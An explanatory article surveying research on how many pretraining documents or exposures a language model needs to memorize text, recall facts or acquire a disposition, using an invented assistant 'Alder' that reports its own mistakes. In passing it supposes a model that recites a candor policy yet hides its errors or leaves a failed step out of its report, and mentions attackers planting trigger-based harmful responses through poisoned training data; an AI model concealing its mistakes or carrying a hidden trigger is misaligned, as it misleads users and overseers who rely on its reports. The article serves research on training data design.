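# How Few Pretraining Examples Are Needed to Instill a Desired Rare Behavior

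## What is counted when asking how few examples suffice

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge and command of language in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Developers use web pages, computer code, scientific papers and, increasingly, text written by other models. Suppose a developer also writes a small set of documents in which an AI system acts in a particular way that ordinary text hardly ever shows, and mixes them into the pretraining data. Will the finished model act as the documents describe, and how many of them does that take?

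Researchers have found that the number of examples needed varies widely with what the model is supposed to learn. They have also counted in different units and used different tests, so figures that look comparable often are not.

### How a document reaches the model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for Claude models represents about 3.5 English characters, so a document of 1,000 tokens fills a little more than a printed page.

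The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that does come next more probable. The penalty for each prediction depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training therefore treats a story in which an AI admits a mistake, a news report about such an AI and a rule telling AIs to admit mistakes all as text to continue. It makes the model better at predicting these documents, but whether the model then behaves like the AI in them is an empirical question.

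Training updates a model's parameters once per batch of texts, not after every document. As the company Hugging Face explains in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, each training step runs a batch through the model, computes how each parameter should move, and then changes the parameters once, using the average. Developers measure batches in tokens so that the figure does not depend on sequence length, and recent models typically use 4 to 60 million tokens per batch. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report 4 million for the smaller of their two open models and 8 million for the larger. The six models of *K2-Horizon* (2026), which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with data and code, use between 8 million and 34 million. A 1,000-token document therefore makes up one part in 4,000 of a 4-million-token batch and about one part in 34,000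 of a 34-million-token batch.

Midtraining follows pretraining and is a shorter stage with more selected data. The model is still trained to predict the next token in documents rather than in conversations with users, although some developers now mix in text in chat format. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *OctoThinker* that the field has no agreed definition of midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use the term only when the mixture keeps some general text, and call training on specialized text alone continued pretraining. A base model has gone through pretraining, and perhaps midtraining, but no further training. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

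Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it towards answers that people or other models prefer, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This takes far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the totals for SmolLM3, another open model, as 8 trillion for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for the middle stages and 37.5 billion for post-training. For Olmo 3 they are 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion. But post-training comes last and acts directly on how the assistant answers, so it can still erase or mask a behavior learned in pretraining.

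These lengths matter when deciding where to put a small set of documents. Ettinger and colleagues reserve small but valuable sources for midtraining, reasoning that such sources may make no difference at pretraining scale. They had broad capabilities in mind, such as mathematics and coding, and a single narrow behavior may need far less text.

Because pretraining runs are expensive, many experiments instead take an existing model and train it further on synthetic documents, which another model writes in the style of ordinary pretraining text. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the documents are not mixed into a trillion tokens of unrelated text, and often no post-training follows. The number of examples that suffices in such an experiment is therefore at best a hint about how many would suffice in pretraining.

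### Documents, exposures and share

The target is whatever the model is supposed to learn. Distinct documents are the different texts that contain it. An exposure is one use of such a text in training, so a document that appears ten times gives ten exposures. A count is an absolute number of documents or exposures, while the share is the fraction of all training tokens that carry the target.

Take 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each in a corpus of one trillion tokens. They come to a million tokens, one millionth of the data. With 4 million tokens per batch the run takes 250,000 steps, so one of the documents turns up about every 250 steps. Modest changes to the plan pull these figures apart (batch size and total length stay fixed unless the plan says otherwise):

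| Plan | Distinct documents | Exposures | Share of tokens | Steps between exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 documents, once each, in 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 |
| One document, 1,000 times, in 1 trillion tokens | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 |
| 1,000 documents, once each, in 10 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 documents, ten times each, in 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25 |
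| 1,000 documents, once each, in 100 billion tokens of midtraining | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25 |

If the corpus grows from one trillion to ten trillion tokens and the number of example documents stays the same, their share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was. So "1,000 documents are enough" and "a millionth of the data is enough" imply different requirements for the next, larger model, even when both come from the same experiment. Share can also mislead. Repeating the documents ten times in pretraining gives the same share and spacing as using them once in a midtraining stage a tenth as long, but it gives ten times as many exposures.

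Spacing also depends on the batch size, which developers choose for other reasons. At 34 million tokens per batch, the trillion-token run has only about 30,000 steps. One of the documents appears about every 30 steps, but it makes up a much smaller part of the update than it would with smaller batches. The share of training data depends on which tokens are counted as carrying the target behavior. If one 20-token sentence in each document states the behavior and the other 980 tokens are background, the share is one in a million counting whole documents and one in fifty million counting only those sentences.

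The number of examples a developer writes can differ from the number used in training. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact and near-identical copies from their web data, reducing it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then deliberately repeated some pages, with those they rated best appearing up to seven times. This process might reduce a thousand near-copies of one text to a single document, which might then appear seven times in training if it rated well.

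### One text many times, or many versions of it

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) count repeated text with the formula D = R × U, where D is the total number of training tokens, R is the number of passes, and U is the number of unique tokens. The formula does not specify whether the repeats are consecutive or spread across the run, or whether they are distributed evenly across all texts or concentrated in a few. Chai and Xiong vary both while keeping the counts the same.

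Examples can also restate a fact in different words. A thousand copies of a sentence and a thousand paraphrases of it both expose a model to the fact a thousand times, but only the copies expose it to the same wording a thousand times. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this contrast by training some models repeatedly on one fact sentence in two formats, and others on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and further statements that follow from the fact. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares repeated source passages with paraphrases at several model sizes and batch sizes.

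*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts with a list of 11 key facts. For each fact, a language model proposes 75 types of document, such as a blog post or an academic paper. It then proposes 40 ideas for each type and writes between one and ten documents for each idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and, if every number from one to ten is equally likely, about 180,000 documents. The number of examples could therefore be given as 11 or 180,000, depending on whether one counts facts or documents.

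There is no settled number of documents per fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 200 to 500 for one method and 10,000 for another. A document's effect can also depend on whether it states the target outright or only hints at it, whether it agrees with the other documents, and how much it looks like something a person would publish. Some experiments in *Believe It or Not* (2025) have a model revise existing documents to change such features, in order to separate the effect of content from the effect of number.

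### What the model is supposed to learn

A developer could want at least six different things from documents about an invented assistant called Alder, which reports its own mistakes.

Exact text is the easiest to define. If the documents contain the sentence "Alder reports every error it finds, including its own", the model should complete it verbatim when given the first few words. A fact is looser, because the model should answer that Alder reports its mistakes however the question is worded. Learning this fact doesn't imply anything about how the model itself behaves. A format is a recurring structure in the output, such as a section called "Known errors" at the end of every report.

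A response to a cue is an output that depends on a feature of the prompt. For example, the model lists its errors when the word "audit" appears and does not when the word is absent. The security literature calls the cue a trigger, since much of that work concerns attackers who plant harmful responses. Withholding the response when the cue is absent matters as much as giving it when the cue is present, so a model that lists its errors after every prompt has not learned the cue.

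When the belief is about the model itself, the model has to connect Alder to itself. If asked what it would do after a mistake, it should describe itself as a system that reports the mistake, and it should reason accordingly. "Belief" here means only that the model consistently answers and reasons as though a statement were true, whether or not it has inner experience.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones absent from the training data. If every document shows Alder reporting bugs in computer code, the model should also admit an error in a tax calculation, halfway through a long task, when nobody has asked and keeping quiet would make its work look better. A disposition is usually what the developer of a well-behaved assistant wants, and it is the furthest removed from what the training text states. A model could recite the sentence about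 Alder, explain Alder's policy to anyone who asks, and still hide its own errors.

### When a behavior counts as instilled

The most lenient test in common use checks only whether the model assigns the inserted text a higher probability than it would have without training on it. A model can pass this test without being able to produce a single sentence of the text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) pairs each training document with a held-out counterpart and compares how much the likelihood of each increased.

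To count as recall, a model's output must reproduce the words of the training text. *Hubble* (2025) gives the model the first 50 tokens of an inserted passage and compares the next 100 it generates with the original. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) separates memorization, which concerns what the parameters encode, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the text in its output. Researchers mostly measure memorization by extraction, which misses some of what a model has memorized. Extraction can also overstate memorization, because a short match may be a coincidence and a model that repeats a line from its prompt has merely copied it.

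A multiple-choice test measures which of the supplied options a model prefers. One version in *Hubble* offers two paraphrases of a sentence, only one of which was in the training data, and the model is right if it gives that one the higher probability. Guessing gets half of these right. For facts, the scoring rule matters as well as the question. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports both a strict and a lenient score, and its questions require the model to apply a fact, combine it with others, or reason about what would follow if it were different.

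In free conversation, the model has to produce the behavior without being given options to choose from. The behavior should also persist through disagreement, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes conversations in which the belief is challenged over several turns. Agent tasks are more demanding still, because the model has to act on the disposition while pursuing some other goal over many steps, with tools such as a file system or a search engine. For example, a model might describe itself as candid in conversation but leave a failed step out of its final report.

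Researchers can run many of these tests on a base model. But users interact with the assistant, so the test closest to the developer's question is one run after post-training, when the model has also learned from many examples chosen for other purposes.

Each stricter test can raise the number of documents needed, and knowing how many suffice for recall is little help in predicting how many agent tasks require. But a model that passes a stricter test won't necessarily pass a less strict one. It might act as Alder does without being able to quote a line about Alder.

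The count also depends on the pass mark. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares training methods by the exposures each needs for the same level of recall, and averages the comparison over levels from 20 to 80 percent so that the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses an algorithm that tracks the score on a knowledge test during pretraining and adjusts how many paraphrased texts to include in each interval of 1,000 steps, so the final count depends directly on the test and the target score. For dispositions, the pass mark is partly a judgment about stakes. An assistant that reports 80 percent of its mistakes might be a success in an experiment but unusable for handling payments.

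Some models report their mistakes without training on any special documents. To find out what the documents contributed, a researcher needs a second model trained the same way but without them. Otherwise, the researcher may credit the documents with something the model would have done anyway.

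## Repeating exact text until a model can recite it

Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce a long stretch of its training text exactly. Researchers can test for it by planting a string in the training data a known number of times, then comparing the model's output with the string token by token. Most people who study memorization want to prevent it, because a model that recites private messages or copyrighted books creates legal problems. A developer who wants a model to learn a sentence can use the same results to estimate how many times to repeat it.

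### Prompts and canaries

The usual test is to prompt the model with the start of a training text and check whether it produces the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k*-token string directly followed by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with that string. The model picks the most probable token at every step, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling. In their experiments *s* was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) shows that requiring an exact match misses recitations with small changes, and misses more of them in larger models.

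The other test plants a random string, known as a canary, and checks how the model ranks it against strings that the researchers could have planted but didn't. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. They then computed the probability that the trained model gave to the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number came first, and the model rated it about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. They convert the rank into a score:

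exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of candidate strings. With a billion candidates, the top-ranked string scores about 30, one in the middle scores 1, and the last scores 0. Each additional point means the rank has halved. "Canary score" is a safer name, because the score does not count exposures, despite its name.

A canary can rank first even when the model would not output it. In the same experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. The canary score therefore detects memorization too weak for the prompting test to reveal, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses it for that purpose on fine-tuned models.

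The canary results also suggested early on that the number of insertions means little without the size of the corpus. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary inserted four times. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which trained on a billion sequences, a canary inserted 10,000 times scored only 10. Part of the gap arises because most of the smaller models went through their data many times, so they saw each inserted copy many times.

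### What log-linear growth means

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues applied the prompting test to GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. These models are far behind current ones, but their training corpus, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often each text occurred in it. They sampled texts that occurred 2 to 900 times. The models rarely recited texts that occurred only a few times. The fraction of texts they recited rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repeats, and it rose in the same way with model size and prompt length. Ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points. The 6-billion-parameter model recited 33 percent of the test sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt.

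Under a log-linear relationship, multiplying the number of copies by a fixed factor always adds the same number of percentage points to the share of texts that models can recite. Suppose, with invented figures, that models can recite 20 percent of texts that occur 10 times and 35 percent of texts that occur 100 times. Then it takes 1,000 occurrences to reach 50 percent and 10,000 to reach 65 percent. The first gain of 15 points takes 90 extra copies, the next takes 900 and the one after that 9,000. The line must bend eventually, since the share can't exceed 100 percent. The relationship also doesn't tell us how many repeats make any particular text recitable, because it describes only the proportion of texts.

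Some apparent memorization is only good guessing. GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, correctly completed about 6 percent of the test sequences, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The effect of repetition was less consistent in other model families. T5 models, which learn to fill in deleted words, recited texts with about 140 occurrences more often than texts with 159 to 196, apparently because many of the less repeated texts were mostly blank space. Studies that only observe existing corpora generally have this weakness, because text that occurs often on the web differs from rare text in other ways.

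### Text planted at known counts

The *Hubble* models avoid that weakness, because their makers assigned the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model has a twin that trained on the same corpus with planted texts added. The planted texts included:

- passages of 1,000 characters from popular and obscure books and from recent Wikipedia articles
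- one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases
- biographies, some of them invented and some from European court records
- chat logs
- questions and answers from standard test sets.

Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some of the smaller sets skipped a few levels. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one. The researchers also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that overlapped with the planted texts, to keep the counts accurate.

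One of their measurements shows how well a model's loss, its average penalty per token, separates planted passages from passages of the same kind that it never saw. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every planted passage has a lower loss than every unseen one. For passages from obscure books in the 500-billion-token corpus, the values were:

| Copies of each passage | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
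|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The larger model did as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64. A model needs more copies of a passage to recite it than to show a lower loss on it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, Wikipedia passages had a measurably lower loss after 4 copies, but differences in recitation only began to appear at 16.

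The larger corpus did dilute memorization. With the same planted texts, nearly every measure rose more slowly with the number of copies in the models that trained on 500 billion tokens. A text with 256 copies came up about every 190 training steps in the short run and about every 930 in the long one, so the model had more time to lose it between exposures. (Whether this holds for other targets is in dispute, and some poisoning experiments point the other way.)

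Memorization also depended on when the copies appeared. In six further runs of the 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the researchers planted the texts only in one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. In intermediate checkpoints, memorization rose while the copies arrived, peaked once the last had passed and then decayed, even for texts with 256 copies. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run. This favors placing a text late in training, for instance in midtraining, if a developer wants the model to retain it.

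### Recitation after very few repeats

Models sometimes recite text that occurs only a handful of times in their training data. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the sequences that Pythia, another open model family, can recite. They set aside sequences that occur at least six times and those that only repeat themselves or count upwards. This left 4.49 percent of the recited sequences for the 70-million-parameter model and 11.34 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model. Much of the English prose that remained was legal or liturgical, which is surprising for supposedly rare text. They conjecture that the model had learned the small differences between versions of a common text, such as translations of the same passage.

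Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that memorization after a single exposure is probably an illusion. From a sample of sequences that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite, they read the rarest 6 percent. Of these, 54 percent followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Another 21 percent were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording, so a search for exact copies misses the other versions. Patterns such as number series made up 17 percent, and the remaining 8 percent combined frequent phrases according to a rule that the prompt made clear. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence first appeared in training could already produce it.

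They also tested single exposures by putting a new 256-token text into one batch for partly trained Pythia models and continuing training for 200 steps. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most 12 tokens in a row, with batches of 128 sequences. It reproduced fewer with larger batches, and Pythia's actual pretraining used batches of 1,024. When the researchers shuffled the text's tokens into random order, the models reproduced about 5. These results make it very unlikely that a 6.9-billion-parameter model memorizes an arbitrary text from one exposure, though larger models might need fewer repeats.

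Other work supports the objection. *Train Once, Answer All* cites earlier findings that models can complete some texts word for word without having seen them verbatim, and gives software licenses and website boilerplate as examples of text that models recite. For fine-tuning, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds that whether a model memorizes a sequence depends on how much of it recurs elsewhere in the data, as email headers and disclaimers do. A document that appears only a few times in the data can therefore contain passages that appear many times.

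But the objection may not apply to every case. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied sequences that Pythia models recite even though they occur five times or fewer. They excluded code and repetitive text. At saved points in training, they simulated an update on each sequence and measured whether the rest of the data pushed the model's prediction the same way or the opposite way. For frequently repeated text, the other data kept undoing what the model had learned, so the model needed more copies to relearn it. For the rare text, the other data had almost no effect on average. A few repeats might therefore be enough when nothing else in the corpus interferes. The evidence is thin because the study used only 32 sequences of each kind per model, and close variants of the rare texts could have helped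 the models memorize them.

### Repetition thresholds in recent work

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared 1 to 128 times. They counted a 32-token stretch as extractable if the model, after a 100-token prompt, had at least a 0.1 percent chance of generating it exactly. Across all repetition levels, only about 1 percent of the stretches met this lenient threshold. Extraction again took a non-trivial number of repeats, and further repeats brought diminishing returns. Prompts from the beginning of an excerpt worked much better than prompts from random places inside it.

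They also trained a model that saw many of its documents rearranged so that it had to fill in a missing middle. The split fell in a different place in each copy of an excerpt. Memorization started more slowly than in ordinary training but then rose roughly in a straight line, and at 128 repeats it was higher when measured on 32-token stretches. The effect of a given number of copies can therefore depend on how the model sees them.

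*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters begins to recite substantially after about 64 exposures, and that larger models need fewer. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) points to much higher counts. Nik Khah counted exact copies of sentences from novels in the training corpus of OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models. The loss of the 1-billion-parameter model separated these sentences from altered versions only weakly (0.60, where 0.5 is chance), and no better for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. For famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the figure was 0.83. The gap between this result and *Hubble*'s is not very surprising, because OLMo-2 trained on trillions of tokens, the sentences had only 10 to 16 words, and most of the altered versions differed from the originals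 by a single word. The result for famous lines also rests on twelve examples, and people quote and discuss such lines in many other texts.

The training method can prevent verbatim recall. *Apertus* (2025) reports none at up to 128 exposures in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The modified training loss skipped some tokens, so the models were never trained to predict a passage in full.

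### Reciting a text without being able to use it

Reciting a sentence shows that a model can continue a particular string, but this ability can be narrow. In *Hubble*, each invented biography ends with a long identification code. Models that had seen enough copies of a biography could produce the code when given all the text before it, but continued with something generic when given only the person's name and the start of the sentence about the code.

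Planting test questions in the training data sometimes lowered accuracy. WinoGrande tests common sense by asking the model which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. Each item has a near-twin in which a small change reverses the answer, and the researchers planted only one item from each pair. *Hubble* models did worse on the twins of planted items than on items they had never seen in any form. When the researchers planted items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as completed sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. The models had learned the exact strings, which interfered with answering the questions.

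*FictionalQA* (2025) finds that models very often learn the facts in a document without memorizing any of its wording. A model may therefore need fewer repetitions to recall a fact in new words than to recite the text that states it.

Being able to recite a sentence is even further from being disposed to act on it. A recitation test for the sentence about Alder reporting its own errors would supply the first few words and score the rest. An assistant that has just deleted the wrong file isn't given those first words. It would have to recognize the deletion as an error, connect itself with Alder and interrupt its work to tell the user, and the memorization experiments measured none of these steps.

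## How many exposures a model needs to recall a fact

A model recalls a fact when it can answer questions about it in words that the training text did not use. Researchers who want an exact count of exposures usually invent the facts, because nobody can count every sentence in a web corpus that states a real fact, such as where Abraham Lincoln was born. The corpus may also contain the test question with its answer.

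### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program picks the values at random and writes a sentence for each one, using one of about 50 templates per attribute. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta.

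Because the draws are random, her birthday gives no clue to her university. Zucchet and colleagues adopted the method in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) because a model can't derive one fact from the others, so a correct answer shows recall rather than reasoning. The one exception in the original biographies is the city of work, which follows from the employer.

In a later part of their series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li count each biography of a person as one exposure, regardless of its wording. With 50 templates for each of six attributes and 720 possible sentence orders, a single person has more than 11 trillion possible biographies, so a thousand exposures can all be different texts.

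### Recall after 1 to 256 exposures

Lu and Zhang used such biographies in *What the Loss Curve Misses* to plot recall against the number of exposures. They divided their invented people evenly into nine groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, spread throughout training. Each biography stated all six facts in random order, and each fact came in one of five wordings. Some models trained only on biographies. Others trained on educational web pages with the biographies of 20,000 people mixed in, and those biographies made up 72 million of the one billion tokens.

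In web text, the models rarely learned facts that they saw eight times or fewer. Recall climbed from 20 to 80 percent as exposures rose from about 10 to 100. A biography took up roughly 63 tokens, so 100 exposures to one person made up about six millionths of the training data.

The models trained only on biographies needed far fewer exposures. On average, they recalled about half of the facts in the groups with one to eight exposures, most of which would not have been recalled if the biographies had been mixed with web text. The number of exposures needed therefore also depends on the other training data. This is probably because web text pushes the parameters in other directions between exposures, and because a model trained only on biographies gets constant practice at connecting names with attributes.

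Lu and Zhang used an easier test than the definition of recall above requires. They prompted the model with one of the five training wordings, cut off just before the answer, and checked whether its top prediction was the first token of the answer. About a fifth of the exposures to each fact used exactly that wording. Lu and Zhang did not test reworded questions.

The models were also small. The largest had 96.6 million parameters, and the one trained on web text had 42.5 million. The smaller of the two *Hubble* models had a billion. Larger models generally learn more from each exposure, so a current model might need fewer exposures than these did. On the other hand, biographies made up 7.2 percent of the web mixture, and a developer who adds only a handful of documents gives the model much less practice with their format.

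### An exposure as a step towards a threshold

Lu and Zhang account for their curves with a simple model. Each exposure to a fact *f* moves the parameters a little closer to giving the right answer, and recall begins once the total progress passes a threshold, τ_f. If every exposure adds the same progress, P_f, the number of exposures needed is

N_f = τ_f / P_f

A fact with a threshold of 3 and progress of 0.1 per exposure (invented figures) takes 30 exposures.

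The progress depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns prediction errors into parameter changes. For each parameter it starts from the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Lu and Zhang trained with a common optimizer from the Adam family, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. Let g_{f,i} be the gradient that the fact contributes to parameter *i*, v_i the average squared gradient of that parameter over all the training text, and η the learning rate, which scales every update. Then

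P_f = η × Σᵢ (g_{f,i}² / √v_i)

An exposure adds less progress where the rest of the data produce large gradients.

Lu and Zhang built this model to study training with 4-bit numbers. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes training cheaper, but the rounding adds errors to the gradients. If the errors average out to zero and have a mean square of s_i², the divisor grows from √v_i to √(v_i + s_i²), and each exposure moves the parameters less. The exposures needed rise by the factor

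m_f = Σᵢ (g_{f,i}² / √v_i) ÷ Σᵢ (g_{f,i}² / √(v_i + s_i²))

The threshold cancels out, so within this model the factor doesn't depend on it. If s_i² equals v_i for every parameter, the factor is √2, and the invented fact takes about 42 exposures instead of 30.

To measure the effect in real training runs, they define an exposure multiplier. For a recall level ℓ, let N_low(ℓ) and N_ref(ℓ) be the exposures at which the low-precision model and the 16-bit reference model first reach that level. The difference on a logarithmic scale is

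Δ(ℓ) = log₂ N_low(ℓ) − log₂ N_ref(ℓ)

and the multiplier is 2 raised to the average of Δ(ℓ) over recall levels of 20, 30 and so on up to 80 percent. If the low-precision model always needs 60 exposures where the reference needs 40, the multiplier is 1.5.

The multiplier for NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, was 1.32 on biographies alone and 1.52 in web text. A fact that takes 40 exposures in 16-bit training on web text would take about 61 in 4-bit training. Part of the gap comes from running the finished model in 4-bit arithmetic as well. When Lu and Zhang ran both models in 16 bits, the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

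The difference barely showed in the loss on held-out text, which rose by 0.5 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second. This loss is an average over tokens, so frequent facts dominate it. In the biography data, half of the tokens that stated a fact were about people with 256 exposures, whose facts both models had learned. So a developer who plants a small set of documents can't tell from the overall loss whether a cheaper training method has made those documents less effective.

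The threshold model is only a partial explanation. It leaves out forgetting and any interaction between facts, and it predicted a multiplier of 1.20 for NVFP4, while the measured value was 1.32. It still ranked 17 variants of the training method almost exactly in order of their measured multipliers. Raising the learning rate did not fix the problem in Lu and Zhang's tests, as it would have if smaller steps were the only cause. With artificial noise at twice the NVFP4 error, about two thirds of the increase in exposures came from random movement in the updates, which a larger step amplifies along with the useful part.

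### Facts that took hundreds of exposures

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found that recall rose more slowly with exposures. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Neltis is a podcast about the business of coffee. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 documents of about 20 tokens each, in the style of blog posts, advertisements or forum replies. Some of the documents only implied the fact. The model also wrote five multiple-choice questions per fact, which never appeared in training.

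In a model with 360 million parameters, accuracy rose from 34 percent without any exposure to 96 percent, climbing steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveling off near 1,000. Guessing among four options should give 25 percent, so the questions leaked a little information about the answers. Questions about a second set of facts, on people with ordinary names, leaked much more. The model answered 60 percent of them correctly without having seen the facts.

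| | *What the Loss Curve Misses*, web text | Gaber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 42.5 million | 360 million |
| Text in one exposure | One sentence of a biography, in one of five wordings | A document of about 20 tokens, from a pool of 200 to 300 |
| Test | Complete a sentence in a training wording | Choose among four answers to a new question |
| Inserted text as a share of training | 7.2 percent | About 0.3 percent in the bilingual runs |
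| Result | 20 to 80 percent recall at about 10 to 100 exposures | Steep gains up to about 300 exposures, level near 1,000 |

(The 0.3 percent follows from the planned number of exposures and the average document length.)

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the range of 10 to 100 describes the middle of one curve and 1,000 the top of the other. Other differences between the experiments could also matter. Answering a new question is harder for a model than completing a sentence with a familiar opening. A model probably learns less from a forum reply that hints at a fact than from a sentence that states it. The biographies also made up a far larger share of the data and were all in one format. Model size can't be the reason, since the larger model should have needed fewer exposures. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

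Gaber and colleagues also found that exposures to a fact in one language barely help a model recall it in another. They fitted accuracy as a linear function of the number of exposures in each language and compared the slopes. In the 360-million-parameter model, an exposure in the other language raised accuracy only 0.9 percent as much as one in the language of the question, averaged over English and Arabic. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent. Facts did not transfer even between two copies of English when the researchers gave each copy its own set of tokens. Documents about Alder written only in English might therefore teach the model very little that it can use in Arabic.

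### Estimates from real text

Other researchers estimate exposures in existing text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more such documents existed, across several sets of questions and for models of up to 176 billion parameters. The researchers reported both correlational and causal evidence for this relationship. They also estimated that models of the time would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions about rare facts.

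In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted the sentences in which the two things it connects, such as an aircraft and its maker, appeared together. They tested each model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to complete statements, one per possible answer, and took the most probable statement as its answer. Depending on the model, accuracy was 26 to 33 percent for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79 to 89 percent for the rest.

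They also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* matches:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

The fitted value of L₀, the error rate that no amount of text removes, was zero. The fitted value of x₀ was 0.88, so the model should answer 12 percent of questions correctly with no matches. α measures how quickly a model learns from additional matches, and ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. With these values, the curve reaches 50 percent accuracy at about 110 matches for the fastest-learning model and 840 for the slowest. These figures are rough, because the curve reaches only 62 percent at 1,000 matches for the fastest-learning model, whose measured accuracy above 1,024 matches was 85 percent.

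Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, did a similar count for a much larger model, an early OLMo with 7 billion parameters. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in which each fact's subject and object occur together. The probability of recall rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of that count, with a correlation of 0.93. They then looked for the cutoff that best separates facts the model knows from those it doesn't. In English it was 108 documents, and it classified 82 percent of the facts correctly.

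The cutoff ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. The Spanish cutoff classified only 60 percent of facts correctly. English text seems to help a model recall many rare facts in other languages with the Latin alphabet, since names often have the same spelling. This fits the finding of Gaber and colleagues that shared tokens help a model carry facts across languages.

All of these counts can include texts that mention two things without stating how they are related. "She flew from Paris to the south of France" mentions Paris and France but doesn't state that Paris is the capital. If many matches are like this, the model has seen the fact fewer times than counted, and the fact looks harder to learn than it is. Gaber and colleagues suggest this may be one reason studies of natural text find slower learning than experiments with planted facts.

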